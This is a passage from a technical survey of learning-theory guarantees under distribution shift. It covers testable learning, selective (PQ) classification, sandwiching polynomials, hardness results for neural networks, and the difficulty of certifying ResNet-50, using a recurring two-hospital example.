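More data do not help, because for any sample size, p can be so small that the sample contains none of the rare patients. In general, no learner with a failure probability below 1/4 can guarantee an excess error below √Y/2. The published proposition gives the limit as Y/4, the corresponding mean squared error.

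The argument also works for a single ReLU and other classes with unbounded outputs. It does not apply to sigmoid networks with a fixed weight bound, because their outputs can't reach 1,000. No such network would fit the rare patient in the first case, so λ would include the error.

### A slightly higher moment is enough

A bound on any moment above the second rules out this construction. Suppose that at both hospitals

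E[y²·g(|y|)] ≤ Y

for some positive function g that increases without limit. The learner picks M so that g(M) = Y/ε², clips A's labels to the range from −M to M, and runs the algorithm for bounded labels.

Clipping changes only labels beyond M, and there the squared change is at most y². Since g(|y|) is at least g(M) for these labels,

E[(y − clipped y)²] ≤ E[y²·g(|y|)] / g(M) ≤ ε².

The error of any function therefore changes by at most ε at either hospital. The guarantee involves four errors: the output's error at B, the best function's error at A, and the error of f\* at each hospital. These contribute at most 4ε, and the learner adds its own ε, so the excess error is at most 5ε. The bound in the published corollary is 4ε, but its argument gives 5ε, though the difference doesn't matter in practice.

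How large M must be depends on the moment. The table uses Y = 1 and ε = 0.1.

| Bounded quantity | g(u) | Clipping level M |
|---|---|---|
| E[y⁴] | u² | 10 |
| E[\|y\|^2.1] | u^0.1 | 10²⁰ |
| E[y²·log(1 + \|y\|)] | log(1 + u) | about 10⁴³ |

On bounded inputs, the kernel method's reference sample grows with M⁴, so it becomes impractically large when the bounded moment is barely above the second. The moment method depends on M mainly through log M, which is about 46 in the second row and 100 in the third, though log M appears in the exponent of d.

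Hospital B cannot check the moment condition on its own labels and has to assume it, as it does with a small λ.

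## Networks that output classes

Hospital A may want a yes-or-no answer instead of a score, for example whether a patient will return within 30 days. A threshold unit outputs 1 (yes) if w·x ≥ b and 0 (no) otherwise, so it computes a halfspace. A hidden layer of k threshold units turns a patient's record into k bits, and the output unit turns those bits into an answer. The network is therefore a function of k halfspaces, and the results below allow any function of the k bits. Error now means the share of wrong answers, including in the definitions of opt and λ.

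None of the certificates so far covers a network that outputs classes. Its output jumps from 0 to 1 at a boundary, while a polynomial has almost the same value on both sides, so the polynomial must be off by at least about 1/2 on one of them. The constant 1/2 already achieves this error, so raising the degree doesn't help. Replacing each threshold with a steep ramp would make the slope finite, but a certificate for the ramp guarantees little about the threshold, because all of hospital B's patients might lie on the ramp, where its output differs from the threshold's.

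### One polynomial above and one below

The sandwiching polynomials mentioned in the section on the single ReLU avoid this problem. The lower one, p₋, and the upper one, p₊, satisfy p₋(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p₊(x) at every possible input x, and the gap p₊ − p₋ is small on average at A.

Take a single feature u that always lies between −1 and 1 and is evenly spread at A, and let f(u) be 1 for u ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. The polynomials

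p₋(u) = u/2 + u²/2 and p₊(u) = 1 + u/2 − u²/2

sandwich f on the whole interval. Their gap is 1 − u², which averages 2/3 at A. The best average gap is 4/9 at degree 4, about 0.14 at degree 20 and 0.03 at degree 100. At the jump itself the gap is at least 1 for every degree. The average can still shrink, because few of A's patients are close to the jump.

Many of B's patients might have u close to 0, but comparing moments would reveal this because the gap is a polynomial. If u = 0 for all of B's patients, the average of u² there is 0 instead of 1/3, and the gap averages 1. This check doesn't work for a single polynomial that is close to f on average, because its distance from f is not a polynomial.

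A test of moments, too, needs sandwiching polynomials. *Moment-Matching Polynomials* (2013) uses the duality that if every distribution with the same low-order moments gives f nearly the same average, then f has low-degree sandwiching polynomials. The small example shows that degree 3 can be too low. Suppose u is −1, 0 and 1 for one sixth, two thirds and one sixth of B's patients. The averages of u, u² and u³ are then the same as at A, but a threshold at 0 and another just above 0 disagree on two thirds of B's patients and on almost none of A's. Therefore, no sandwiching pair of degree 3 or lower can have an average gap below 2/3.

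For networks, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2026), in *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension*, start from two ramps. The upper ramp starts rising at a distance ρ outside the yes region and reaches full height at the boundary. The lower ramp starts rising at the boundary and reaches full height at a distance ρ inside. Both slopes are of order 1/ρ, so Jackson's theorem gives a polynomial close to each ramp in a ball, as it did for Lipschitz networks. Outside the ball, that polynomial could cross f, so they add a high even power of the distance from the origin, which is tiny in the inner half of the ball and outgrows the polynomial outside the ball.

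The two ramps differ only within ρ of a boundary. With k units, that region contains a share of order kρ of A's patients, provided that A's inputs do not concentrate near any flat boundary. The argument therefore again requires the anti-concentration assumption, which Lipschitz networks did not need.

### Refusing single patients

A learner can also use sandwiching polynomials in PQ learning, where it outputs a classifier h and a selector that decides for each of B's patients whether h should answer. In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) gave the first efficient PQ learning algorithms for halfspaces, their intersections and several other classes. These algorithms need the average squared gap between the polynomials to be small and the polynomials' coefficients to be bounded. Squaring gives great weight to rare inputs on which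 the polynomials are large, so for some classes the polynomials known to meet the first condition have much higher degree.

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* removed both requirements in May 2026. A small average gap is enough, as *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* had already shown for learners that accept or reject a test set as a whole. Let λ_A and λ_B be the errors at the two hospitals of the best joint function f\*, so that λ = λ_A + λ_B. For a chosen refusal rate η, the learner guarantees with high probability that

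- the selector refuses at most a share η of A's patients,
- the share of B's patients who receive a wrong answer is at most λ_B + (λ_A + opt)/η + ε.

If opt = λ_A = 0.01 and λ_B = 0.02, raising the refusal rate from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the bound from 0.22 + ε to 0.06 + ε. Some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues showed in 2020 that in some simple cases every learner has an error or a refusal rate of order √λ_A.

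The bound limits wrong answers as a share of all of B's patients. If the selector refuses most patients, the error rate among the rest can be much higher than the bound. The share refused at B is at most η plus the total variation distance between the two input distributions.

### How the filter works

The selector comes from a filter that searches for kinds of patients who are far more common at B than at A. Let c = 1/η be the excess that the filter allows.

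1. **Classifier.** Fit a polynomial of degree ℓ to A's labelled data by minimising the mean absolute error, and turn it into a yes-or-no classifier h with a cutoff.
2. **Candidates.** Draw new unlabelled samples from both hospitals. Split the patients by h's answer. For each answer, consider all polynomials of degree ℓ whose absolute value is small on average over A's patients with that answer, and whose mean square at A is below a fixed limit.
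3. **Extreme inputs.** Remove any patient from B's sample on whom some candidate is extremely large.
4. **Search.** Find the candidate with the largest average over B's remaining patients with the matching answer. If this average is at most ε, stop.
5. **Removal.** Otherwise, find the lowest cutoff τ such that patients with |p(x)| > τ and that answer are more than c times as common in B's sample as in A's, by a small margin Δ. Remove them from B's sample, record the rule and return to step 4.

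The selector applies the test from step 3 and all recorded rules to each new patient. The search in step 4 is a convex optimisation problem over the polynomial's coefficients, so a computer can solve it in time polynomial in the number of coefficients and the sample sizes.

Suppose 0.1% of patients at A take some drug, and 30% do at B. Let x₂ be 1 for patients on the drug and 0 for everyone else, so the average of x₂² is 300 times as high at B. With c = 10, if the search settles on a multiple of x₂², the filter removes the patients on the drug in two rounds, one for those with the answer yes and one for those with the answer no. The selector then refuses 30% of B's patients but only 0.1% of A's. The kernel test for bounded data would have refused all of B's patients.

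A suitable cutoff always exists in step 5. The average of |p| equals the area under the curve showing the share of patients with |p| above each τ. If B's curve never exceeded c times A's curve plus Δ, the average at B would be at most ε, and the filter would already have stopped. Each round removes at least a share Δ of B's original sample, so the filter runs for at most 1/Δ rounds. This limit can be large, and the published formula puts it at about 46 million for d = 100, degree 2, c = 10, ε = 0.1 and a hypercontractivity constant of 1.

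The removal rule limits the refusal rate at A to at most about 1/c = η. Each removal takes at least c times as large a share of B's patients as of A's, and B cannot lose more than all its patients.

### Why the average gap is enough

Consider the patients for whom h answers yes and f\* answers no. For them h·(1 − f\*) is 1, and since p₋ never exceeds f\*, it is at most h·(1 − p₋). The rest of the argument has two steps:

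- Among B's accepted patients, the average of h·(1 − p₋) is at most c times its average at A, plus a small error. Otherwise the filter would have continued.
- At A, the average of h·(1 − p₋) exceeds the share of these disagreements by at most the average gap between p₊ and p₋.

The same argument with p₊ covers the patients for whom h outputs no and f\* outputs yes. The disagreement between h and f\* among B's accepted patients is therefore at most about c times their disagreement at A. Their disagreement at A is at most λ_A + opt plus a small error. Adding λ_B gives the bound.

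This argument uses only the gap, not its square, because the filter compares averages of h times a polynomial. These averages generalise the Chow parameters, which are the averages of a yes-or-no function times single coordinates and give the method its name. The filter of Goel and colleagues does not use the classifier and compares averages of squared polynomials instead.

### The number of units and the accuracy

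The running time is polynomial in d if the number of hidden units, ε and η are constant and A's inputs follow an isotropic log-concave distribution. Such a distribution has mean zero, variance 1 in every direction and a density whose logarithm is concave. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* lists no earlier result for this case. Klivans and colleagues had already obtained a result for Gaussian inputs by combining their polynomials with the 2024 filter. Their construction excludes exponential tails, which log-concave distributions can have, and the known sandwiching polynomials for log-concave distributions come without a bound on the coefficients.

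In general, the running time is polynomial in d^ℓ, where ℓ is the degree needed for an average gap of εη/8. The table omits constant and logarithmic factors in the Gaussian rows. The last column uses k = 3, ε = 0.2 and η = 0.5, and replaces the unspecified O(k) with k.

| A's inputs | Output unit | Degree ℓ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | yes if all k units give 1 | k³/(εη)⁴ | 270,000 |
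| Gaussian | any function of the k units | k⁵/(εη)⁴ | 2.4 million |
| isotropic log-concave | any function of the k units | exp((log(log(k)/(εη)))^O(k)/(εη)⁴) | a number with about 60,000 digits |

The result for log-concave inputs is polynomial in d, with an exponent doubly exponential in the number of units. Even the degrees for Gaussian inputs are too high for any computation. They may be far higher than necessary, since in the example with one evenly spread feature, a degree of about 30 reduces the average gap to 0.1. The polynomial dependence on k for Gaussian inputs is new. *Fooling functions of halfspaces under product distributions* (Gopalan, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2010) combined approximations of the single units, which led to a degree exponential in k.

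Networks with wide hidden layers take less time to learn when the hidden units are simple. In a DNF formula, each of s hidden units checks whether certain bits have certain values, and the output is yes if any unit fires. When the input bits are independent fair coin flips and ε and η are constant, the new filter learns these networks in time d^O(log² s). The best earlier exponent was about √s.

### Accepting a hospital that is almost the same

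Moment-matching tests are not tolerant, because they can reject B at a total variation distance far below any reasonable tolerance θ. Suppose B's patients follow A's distribution, except that one in a million has a laboratory value 1,000 standard deviations from the mean. The distance is about 10⁻⁶, but the mean square of that value doubles, so with enough data the learner rejects B. The filter would remove those patients and keep the others.

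The tolerant learner runs the filter with some c > 1 and then measures the share q of B's patients that the selector refuses. Each removal affects B at least c times as much as A, so the share refused at A is at most about q/c. If the distributions are within θ, the two shares differ by at most θ. Then q ≤ q/c + θ, or

q ≤ cθ/(c − 1).

The learner rejects the hospital if q is clearly above this limit. Otherwise it accepts, and h answers for every patient. The learner's error bound, given in the first section, includes the term cθ/(c − 1) because it counts an error for every patient the selector would have refused.

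With the earlier error values and θ = 0.01, choosing c = 2 gives a bound of 0.02 + 2 × 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.08, plus ε. The published summary bound, λ + opt + 4√θ + ε, gives 0.44 + ε for the same values. The published bound is looser here because it keeps the factor on the training errors close to 1, which is a poor choice when those errors are small.

Tolerance covers smaller shifts when there are many features. If ages are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 years and B's patients are one year older on average, the distance is about 0.02. If 100 independent features all shift by the same fraction of a standard deviation, the distance is about 0.2, and c = 2 adds 0.4 to the bound. Pointwise refusal works better under such a shift. Hardly any of B's patients are of a kind more than ten times as common at B as at A, so a filter with c = 10 would refuse few of them, but it would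 multiply the training errors by ten.

### Networks that output numbers

Chandrasekaran and colleagues' algorithms for real-valued networks guarantee neither tolerance nor pointwise refusal. As of December 2026, no published result appears to guarantee either one for such networks.

Some of the parts needed for a certificate already exist. On the inputs that it accepts, the 2024 filter of Goel and colleagues keeps the mean square of every low-degree polynomial at B within a factor of 200/α of its value at A, for a chosen α below 1. It works for Gaussian and other isotropic log-concave training inputs. Applying this bound to the difference between the fitted polynomial and one that approximates f\* would limit how much their distance grows from A to B, which the moment test does now. But the distance could still grow by a factor of √(200/α), which is more than 14. In the example from the first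 section, where scores lie between 0 and 1, the distance of 0.22 at A would give a bound of more than 3 at B. The certificate would therefore be informative only for a network that fits A's labels almost perfectly.

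## Which assumptions and running times are unavoidable

The certificates so far depend on conditions on hospital A's inputs, and most of their running times grow steeply with accuracy, depth or width. Lower bounds can show which of these conditions and running times the problem itself requires and which come only from approximating networks by polynomials. Most lower bounds are reductions, which show that a fast learner would also solve a problem for which nobody knows a fast algorithm, such as breaking a cryptographic scheme. Statistical query (SQ) bounds don't need to assume that such a problem is hard, but they cover only algorithms that access the data through slightly inaccurate averages, such as gradient descent and moment matching.

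### When A's inputs can follow any distribution

Suppose hospital A knows nothing about the distribution of its patients' records, the classifiers give yes-or-no answers, and some function in the class produces the labels exactly. Klivans and colleagues proved in May 2026 that TDS learning is then equivalent to PQ learning, which lets the learner refuse individual patients. An efficient algorithm for either task gives one for the other.

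One direction works like the tolerant learner for classifiers, rejecting B as a whole if a PQ learner's selector abstains on a clearly larger share of B's patients than it is allowed to at A.

The other direction starts from a learner that can only reject B as a whole and builds one that refuses single patients:

1. **Run the TDS learner.** If it accepts, its classifier answers for all of B's patients.
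2. **Turn a rejection into a test of one patient.** Suppose the learner uses m of B's inputs and tends to reject them, while it would accept m new inputs from A. Start with m inputs from A and replace them one at a time with inputs from B. The chance of acceptance falls by at least 0.003 along the way, so some replacement lowers it by at least 0.003/m. Fix the other m − 1 inputs at that point. The learner's decision now depends on a single patient, and it accepts slightly more often if that patient comes from A.
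3. **Sort the patients.** Send a patient to the right if the learner accepts and to the left if it rejects. Then repeat the whole procedure within each group.
4. **Stop.** A group is final once the TDS learner accepts there, or once patients from one of the hospitals hardly ever reach it.

If the learner accepted a group, its classifier gives the answer for that group. The selector refuses to answer for groups where A's patients are rare. These refusals use up little of the limit on refusals, because that limit applies to A. Any answer is acceptable for groups where B's patients are rare.

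Each test favours the correct side by about 1/m. After T rounds, the drift is about T/m, while chance moves a patient by about √T, so separating the hospitals takes about m²·log(1/ε) rounds. Patients who have gone right the same number of times share a group, which keeps the number of groups near T²/2 instead of 2ᵀ. For m = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, with constants set to one, that is 2.3 million rounds and 2.6 trillion groups. The reduction is therefore impractical as an algorithm, but it is useful for transferring hardness results.

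Standard boosting methods also combine many weak tests, but they reweight the patients instead of separating them into groups. They fail here because the TDS learner might accept the reweighted patients, and its classifier could then have a high error on the real ones. When the patients are separated, an acceptance on one group remains valid whatever happens in the others.

The proof runs the TDS learner on A's patients in one group at a time. The learner must therefore work for every training distribution, or at least under a condition that still holds within each group, such as bounded inputs. A Gaussian assumption doesn't meet this requirement, because Gaussian inputs restricted to a group are no longer Gaussian. Klivans and colleagues leave open whether the equivalence holds for a fixed training distribution.

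### Halfspaces, DNF formulas and a single ReLU

A conjunction is true if each of its yes-or-no features has the required value, and a DNF formula is true if at least one of its conjunctions is true. Kalai and Kanade showed in 2021 that PQ learning of conjunctions is at least as hard as learning DNF formulas. The equivalence between PQ and TDS learning extends this result to TDS learning.

A PQ learner for conjunctions can be used to learn DNF formulas. Let the formula have s conjunctions. Suppose hospital A has only no-cases, where the formula is false, and hospital B has an even mix of no-cases and yes-cases, where it is true. All of A's labels are "no", which is consistent with each of the s conjunctions, so the PQ learner's guarantee must hold for all of them. At least one conjunction covers at least 1/s of the yes-cases. On nearly all of these, the learner must either answer yes or refuse,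 and on the no-cases it rarely does either. The rule "yes if the learner answers yes or refuses" therefore finds a good part of the yes-cases with few false alarms. Repeating this on the remaining yes-cases gives a learner for the whole formula.

A conjunction is a halfspace whose boundary stays some distance from every input, and this distance, called the margin, shrinks only polynomially with the number of features. Assuming a margin therefore does not remove the hardness. For general halfspaces, TDS learning to error ε is at least as hard as learning an intersection of about 1/ε halfspaces from arbitrary inputs. Klivans and colleagues call it a long-standing open question whether an intersection of even two halfspaces can be learned in polynomial time.

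The best known algorithm for DNF formulas of polynomial size on n features takes time 2^O(n^(1/3)), and *Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes* (2026) notes that nobody has improved on it in over two decades. In November 2026, Vardi proved in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* that a polynomial-time algorithm would contradict a common assumption in cryptography, which strengthens the evidence that none exists. The assumption is that for some β between 1/2 and 1, no algorithm solves the n-dimensional learning with errors (LWE) problem in time 2^O(n^β). LWE is the task of distinguishing random linear equations with small errors, modulo a whole number, from pure noise. Under this assumption, Vardi's result and the equivalence together rule out efficient TDS learning of halfspaces for arbitrary training inputs, even with a margin.

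The equivalence covers only yes-or-no functions, so what follows for networks that output numbers is an inference. On features coded 0 and 1, a single ReLU computes a conjunction of r features exactly:

max(0, x₁ + … + x_r − (r − 1)).

The constant can enter through an extra input that is always 1. Suppose a TDS learner for a single ReLU worked for every bounded training distribution, in time polynomial in d, 1/ε and the length of the weight vector. Answering yes whenever its prediction exceeds 1/2 would then give an efficient TDS learner for conjunctions. Each wrong answer has a squared error of at least 1/4, so a root-mean-square error of ε allows at most a 4ε² fraction of answers to be wrong.

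This hardness does not contradict the 2^O(1/ε) running time for a ReLU with a weight vector of length 1 on the unit ball. Scaling a conjunction of 100 features to that setting shrinks the gap between the outputs for yes and no to about 0.001, so ε must be even smaller. The hardness suggests that no method, whether or not it uses polynomials, can run in time polynomial in 1/ε for all bounded inputs. It does not rule out a running time that grows much more slowly than an exponential.

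### Whether the kernel test needs hypercontractivity

The kernel method for bounded inputs also assumes that A's inputs are hypercontractive, so that the test passes when there is no shift. None of these hardness results shows that this assumption is necessary, and a short calculation suggests that it isn't.

Rare features make the published test's ratio unstable. The proof only requires comparing polynomials v·ψ(x) where v has squared length at most 4B and B is the limit used in the fit, so a test could instead measure the largest *difference* in mean squares over these polynomials. For the earlier rare condition, the ratio was 2, but the difference is only 10⁻⁶.

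Let A be the largest value of K(x, x), as before. With N inputs from each hospital, sampling error changes the largest difference by about 4AB/√N, for any distribution in the ball, so an N of order (AB)²/ε⁴ is enough. Finding the largest difference is again an eigenvalue problem in kernel values. For A = B = 10 and ε = 0.1, with constants set to one, N is 10⁸, compared with about 10⁷⁹ in the published formula.

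### Asking for labels

Klivans and colleagues avoid the hardness for halfspaces by letting the learner query the label of any input it constructs, provided it does so before it receives B's data. With these queries, the learner achieves PQ learning in time polynomial in the number of features n, 1/ε and log(1/δ), without conditions on either hospital's inputs.

The learner draws Gaussian points, asks for their labels (1 or −1), multiplies each point by its label, and averages the results. This average has nearly the same direction as the halfspace's weight vector w, so the learner can classify every input that is far enough from the boundary. If most of A's inputs are close to the boundary, the learner first applies a Forster transform, a linear change of coordinates followed by scaling every input to length 1. Afterwards, at least a fraction 1/(4n) of the inputs the transform covers are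 at distance 1/(2√n) or more from the boundary. The learner classifies these and repeats the procedure with the rest, refusing only the few that remain at the end.

For 100 features and ε = δ = 0.1, the published formulas give an upper bound of about 1.5 trillion queries. In a medical application, each query would require the outcome for an invented patient, which no hospital can find out. The method suits problems where a program or simulation produces the labels.

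### Hardness from depth

Even with Gaussian training inputs, lower bounds for ordinary learning apply to certificates, by a short argument:

1. Take examples whose labels come from a function in the class. Give half of them to a TDS learner as A's data and the other half, without labels, as B's.
2. The input distributions are equal, so the learner accepts with high probability.
3. Both opt and λ are zero, so its predictor has error at most ε.

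A TDS learner is thus also an ordinary learner for noise-free labels. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) showed in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* that this task is hard for ReLU networks with two hidden layers, even with Gaussian inputs. To reach squared error polynomially small in d, an SQ algorithm needs more than polynomially many queries or averages of more than polynomial precision. They also showed that any polynomial-time learner, SQ or not, would give a quasipolynomial-time attack on learning with rounding, a variant of LWE that rounds the results of the equations instead of adding random errors.

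The proof starts with a function of d bits that is hard to learn, such as the parity of an unknown subset of the bits. It turns each example into a Gaussian one by drawing d positive magnitudes and using the bits as their signs. The hard-to-learn network must recover the bits from the signs, but it is continuous, so it cannot jump from 0 to 1 at zero. Chen and colleagues therefore add a component that suppresses the output whenever any coordinate is too close to zero. Anyone with the bits' label and the magnitudes can compute the network's output, so a learner for the network would also learn the function of the bits. A similar construction by Daniely and Vardi in 2021 needed three hidden layers.

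Researchers had doubted that a statistical query (SQ) lower bound was possible without label noise. Vempala and Wilmes had shown that a polynomial number of queries is enough to learn a class whenever any two of its functions differ almost everywhere. Their result does not apply to the networks of Chen and colleagues, because any two of those networks agree on a sizeable share of the inputs.

*Information Loss Is All You Need* (Qian, November 2026) strengthens the evidence that no efficient algorithm can learn networks with two hidden layers. It assumes that certain lattice problems, such as approximating the length of a lattice's shortest nonzero vector, are hard in the worst case. No efficient algorithm for them is known, even for quantum computers. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time learner can reach a squared error of 1/100, even when the inputs are uniform on a finite grid and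 the labels lie between 0 and 1 without noise. So bounded, evenly spread training inputs do not make these networks easy to learn, even to moderate accuracy. The theorem is purely asymptotic, and by the paper's formulas, the smallest network in the family has more than 10⁸⁰ inputs.

These results rule out a running time polynomial in d, 1/ε and the size of the network all at once. They are consistent with the TDS algorithms of Chandrasekaran and colleagues, whose running times are exponential in the relevant parameters when the network grows with d. They do not show that the time must grow exponentially with depth. The chain of ReLUs that required a polynomial of exponential degree computes only a multiple of a single ReLU, and polynomial-time algorithms exist for a single unit without label noise or shift.

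Label queries help less as networks get deeper. Chen and colleagues cite an efficient query algorithm for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn ReLU networks of some constant depth or more to a small constant error on Gaussian inputs, even if it can ask for the label of any point.

### Hardness with one hidden layer

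Networks with a single hidden layer are already hard to learn if the labels contain a little noise. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) shows this for ReLU networks with d-dimensional Gaussian inputs, width growing faster than √(d·log d), and polynomially small Gaussian label noise. No polynomial-time algorithm can predict noticeably better than a constant in this setting unless a quantum computer can efficiently approximate shortest lattice vectors.

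The hard network's output depends only on a single weighted sum w·x. The output is a periodic zigzag that rises and falls at least 2√d times per unit of w·x, and a sum of ReLUs can match it exactly over any bounded range. The noise makes it infeasible to find the direction w.

This result also applies to certificates, even though a TDS learner without shift guarantees only 3·opt + ε. Suppose the target is a zigzag with values between 0 and 1/2, whose standard deviation is about 0.14, and the noise has size 0.001. With ε = 0.1, the certified error would be at most 0.103, compared with about 0.14 for a constant prediction. The result therefore rules out efficient certificates for networks this steep, even at constant ε.

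The zigzag needs output weights of both signs, because a sum of ReLUs with positive weights is convex and cannot fall after it has risen. Chen and colleagues had listed learning networks with only positive output weights as an open problem. Zheng solved it for networks without bias terms in *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs* (October 2026). The algorithm is polynomial in all parameters and requires no conditions on the hidden units' directions, but it does not test for shift, so it does not yet give a certificate.

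*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states a narrower lower bound for weights of both signs and noiseless labels. It covers algorithms limited to correlational queries, which use the labels only through averages of the label times some function of the input. With k sigmoid or ReLU units and Gaussian inputs, such an algorithm needs d^Ω(log k) queries or similarly precise averages. The bound applies to the moment-based certificates, even for one hidden layer of sigmoids, because the least-squares polynomial fit uses the labels only through such averages and the moment test does not use them at all. The certificates' running time has a power of k in the exponent of d, while the lower bound has log k.

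### Accuracy and the factor of three

Without distribution shift, statistical query (SQ) algorithms need time d^poly(1/ε) to learn a single ReLU to error opt + ε with arbitrary labels, even for Gaussian inputs. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite two 2020 papers for this result, one by Diakonikolas, Kane and Zarifis and one by Goel, Gollakota and Klivans. This lower bound is similar to the certificate's running time, but it doesn't show that the certificate needs that much time.

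Suppose the labels are 1 or −1 and almost random, so that predicting 0 has error 1 and the best ReLU has error 0.95. An agnostic learner must get close to 0.95, but when there is no shift, a TDS learner only has to guarantee error 3 × 0.95 + ε, which predicting 0 satisfies. *Approximation Schemes for ReLU Regression* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for Gaussian inputs whose error is within a constant multiple of the best ReLU's. Lower bounds for ordinary learning therefore cannot rule out a polynomial-time certificate for a ReLU under Gaussian inputs, and a proof that rules one out would have to use the shift.

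Classifiers had the same problem until November 2026. Agnostic SQ learning of halfspaces under Gaussian inputs takes time d^Ω(1/ε²), but the only known lower bound for TDS learning was about d^Ω(log(1/ε)). Stavropoulos closed part of the gap with the stricter requirement mentioned in the first section, which limits the shift multiaccuracy error of a classifier h:

SMAE(h) = the maximum over f in F of (Pr_B[h ≠ f] − Pr_A[y ≠ f]).

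The subscripts name the hospital, and the requirement is SMAE(h) ≤ ε. Two inequalities connect this measure to the earlier ones:

SMAE(h) ≤ MAE(h) + disc(h)

error of h at B ≤ SMAE(h) + λ

Here MAE(h), the multiaccuracy error, is the same maximum with A's inputs in both places, and disc(h) is the discrepancy from domain adaptation theory. The second inequality follows from applying the definition to the best joint function f\*. The rate at which h disagrees with f\* at B is at most f\*'s error at A plus SMAE(h), and adding f\*'s error at B gives the bound λ + SMAE(h), which does not include opt.

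Choosing the classifier with the lowest training error does not always make MAE(h) small. If A's labels are coin flips, every classifier is wrong half the time. The classifier that always answers yes therefore has as low an error as any other, but it disagrees with "always no" on every patient, which is more than the error rate of 1/2 allows. A predictor that flips a coin disagrees with every classifier half the time, so it meets the requirement. A known method constructs such randomised predictors by calling an agnostic learner repeatedly, and the existing tests for shift then bound disc(h). The known upper bounds therefore still hold for the stricter definition.

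The lower bound comes from the case without shift, where SMAE(h) equals MAE(h). Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues showed in 2026 how to turn any efficient method for achieving MAE(h) ≤ ε into an agnostic learner with excess error of order √ε. For halfspaces, an agnostic learner with that accuracy needs time d^Ω(1/(√ε)²) = d^Ω(1/ε), so a TDS learner under the new definition does too. The best known algorithm takes about d^O(1/ε²). With ε = 0.1 and constants set to one, the lower bound on the running time is d^10, and the best known algorithm takes about d^100.

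The amount of data is a much smaller obstacle. Stavropoulos also shows that the necessary sample size depends on the class's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its functions can fit random labels. For halfspaces, the resulting upper bound is about d/ε² inputs times a polynomial in 1/ε, and the lower bound is about √d/ε inputs. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the upper bound is about 10,000 inputs times the polynomial factor, and the lower bound is about 100 inputs.

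Stavropoulos defines the new measure only for yes-or-no classes. For networks that output numbers, opt disappears from the bound by a simpler route, which the published proof does not take. The fitted polynomial p̂ minimises the squared error over a convex set of polynomials. For every p in that set, the mean squared distance on A's labelled sample therefore satisfies

‖p̂ − p‖² ≤ err(p)² − err(p̂)².

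If p approximates f\*, then p̂ is within about err(f\*; D) of f\* at A, whereas the triangle inequality gave the weaker bound opt + err(f\*; D). In the first section's example, this reduces the distance from 0.22 to 0.12 and the bound at B from 0.37 to λ = 0.27, plus terms of order ε. The existing learners satisfy this stronger bound without modification.

The improvement does not make the agnostic lower bounds apply. Without shift, λ equals 2·opt, so in the example with nearly random labels the bound is 2 × 0.95 = 1.9, and predicting 0 still satisfies it.

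### Upper and lower bounds by class

The upper bounds for networks that output numbers treat the activation's steepness as a constant. "Polynomial" means polynomial in d, 1/ε and the sizes of the network and its weights. The hardness results for DNF formulas and for ReLU networks with one or two hidden layers depend on cryptographic or lattice assumptions.

| Network and training inputs | Best known time for a certificate | What lower bounds rule out | Gap |
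|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of sigmoids with short weight vectors, bounded inputs | poly(d, M, 1/ε) | Nothing | Only the power of the polynomial |
| One hidden layer of k sigmoids, Gaussian inputs | d^poly(k, log(M/ε)) | Fewer than d^Ω(log k) correlational queries | A power of k against log k in the exponent |
| Single ReLU, bounded inputs | poly(d, M) · 2^O(1/ε) | Polynomial time for arbitrary bounded inputs, if DNF formulas are hard (inferred) | Anything between polynomial and exponential in 1/ε |
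| Single ReLU, Gaussian inputs | d^poly(log M, 1/ε) | Nothing for the TDS guarantee; SQ time below d^poly(1/ε) for error opt + ε | Whether a polynomial-time certificate exists |
| One hidden layer of k ReLUs, Gaussian inputs | d^poly(k, log M, W/ε) | Polynomial time with slightly noisy labels, once k outgrows √(d·log d) | Noise-free labels and narrower networks |
| Two hidden layers of ReLUs, Gaussian inputs | d^poly(k, log M, W²/ε) | Polynomial time, even without label noise | How fast the time must grow with depth |
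| One threshold unit, Gaussian inputs | about d^O(1/ε²) | SQ time below d^Ω(1/ε), under shift multiaccuracy | 1/ε² against 1/ε in the exponent |
| Yes if all k threshold units give 1, Gaussian inputs | about d^O(k⁶/ε²) | SQ time below about d^Ω(log k + 1/ε), under shift multiaccuracy | k⁶ against log k in the exponent |
| One threshold unit, arbitrary inputs | Polynomial with label queries | Polynomial time without queries, if DNF formulas are hard | How far above polynomial the time must be |

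## A trained deep network of practical size

ResNet-50 is a widely used image classifier with 50 layers and about 25 million weights. It is usually trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photos in 1,000 classes. Let A be the source of these photos and B the source of the photos a user wants to classify.

The theorem for bounded data requires bounded inputs and bounded labels, and both conditions are easily met. A photo has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers, each with a fixed range. After the usual rescaling, the longest possible input is an all-white image with length about 950, so every photo lies in a ball of radius R = 950. The labels are bounded because a question such as "is this a dog?" has the answer 0 or 1. The remaining conditions concern the architecture, the steepness of the network and the distribution of the photos.

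### Fitting ResNet-50 into the definition

The definition of a network allows weight matrices, an activation function that acts on each coordinate separately, and one number as output. ResNet-50 has 1,000 outputs, so a certificate would have to treat one class at a time. Its other parts fit after some rewriting:

- **Convolutions** apply the same few weights at every position of the image. Written as a matrix, a convolution repeats each weight once per position, up to 3,136 times in the layers after the first.
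- **Batch normalization** rescales each feature. After training the scale is fixed, so it can become part of the neighbouring weight matrix.
- **Residual connections** add a block's input x to its output g(x). In ResNet-50 these inputs are mostly outputs of a ReLU and never negative, so additional ReLU units can carry them past the block unchanged.
- **Max pooling** takes the largest of several values, and max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a) uses only a ReLU and sums.

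The rewritten network computes the same function, but its weight bound W is very large. Every repeated weight counts separately, and the residual connections alone add as many as 802,816 weights of size 1 to a layer.

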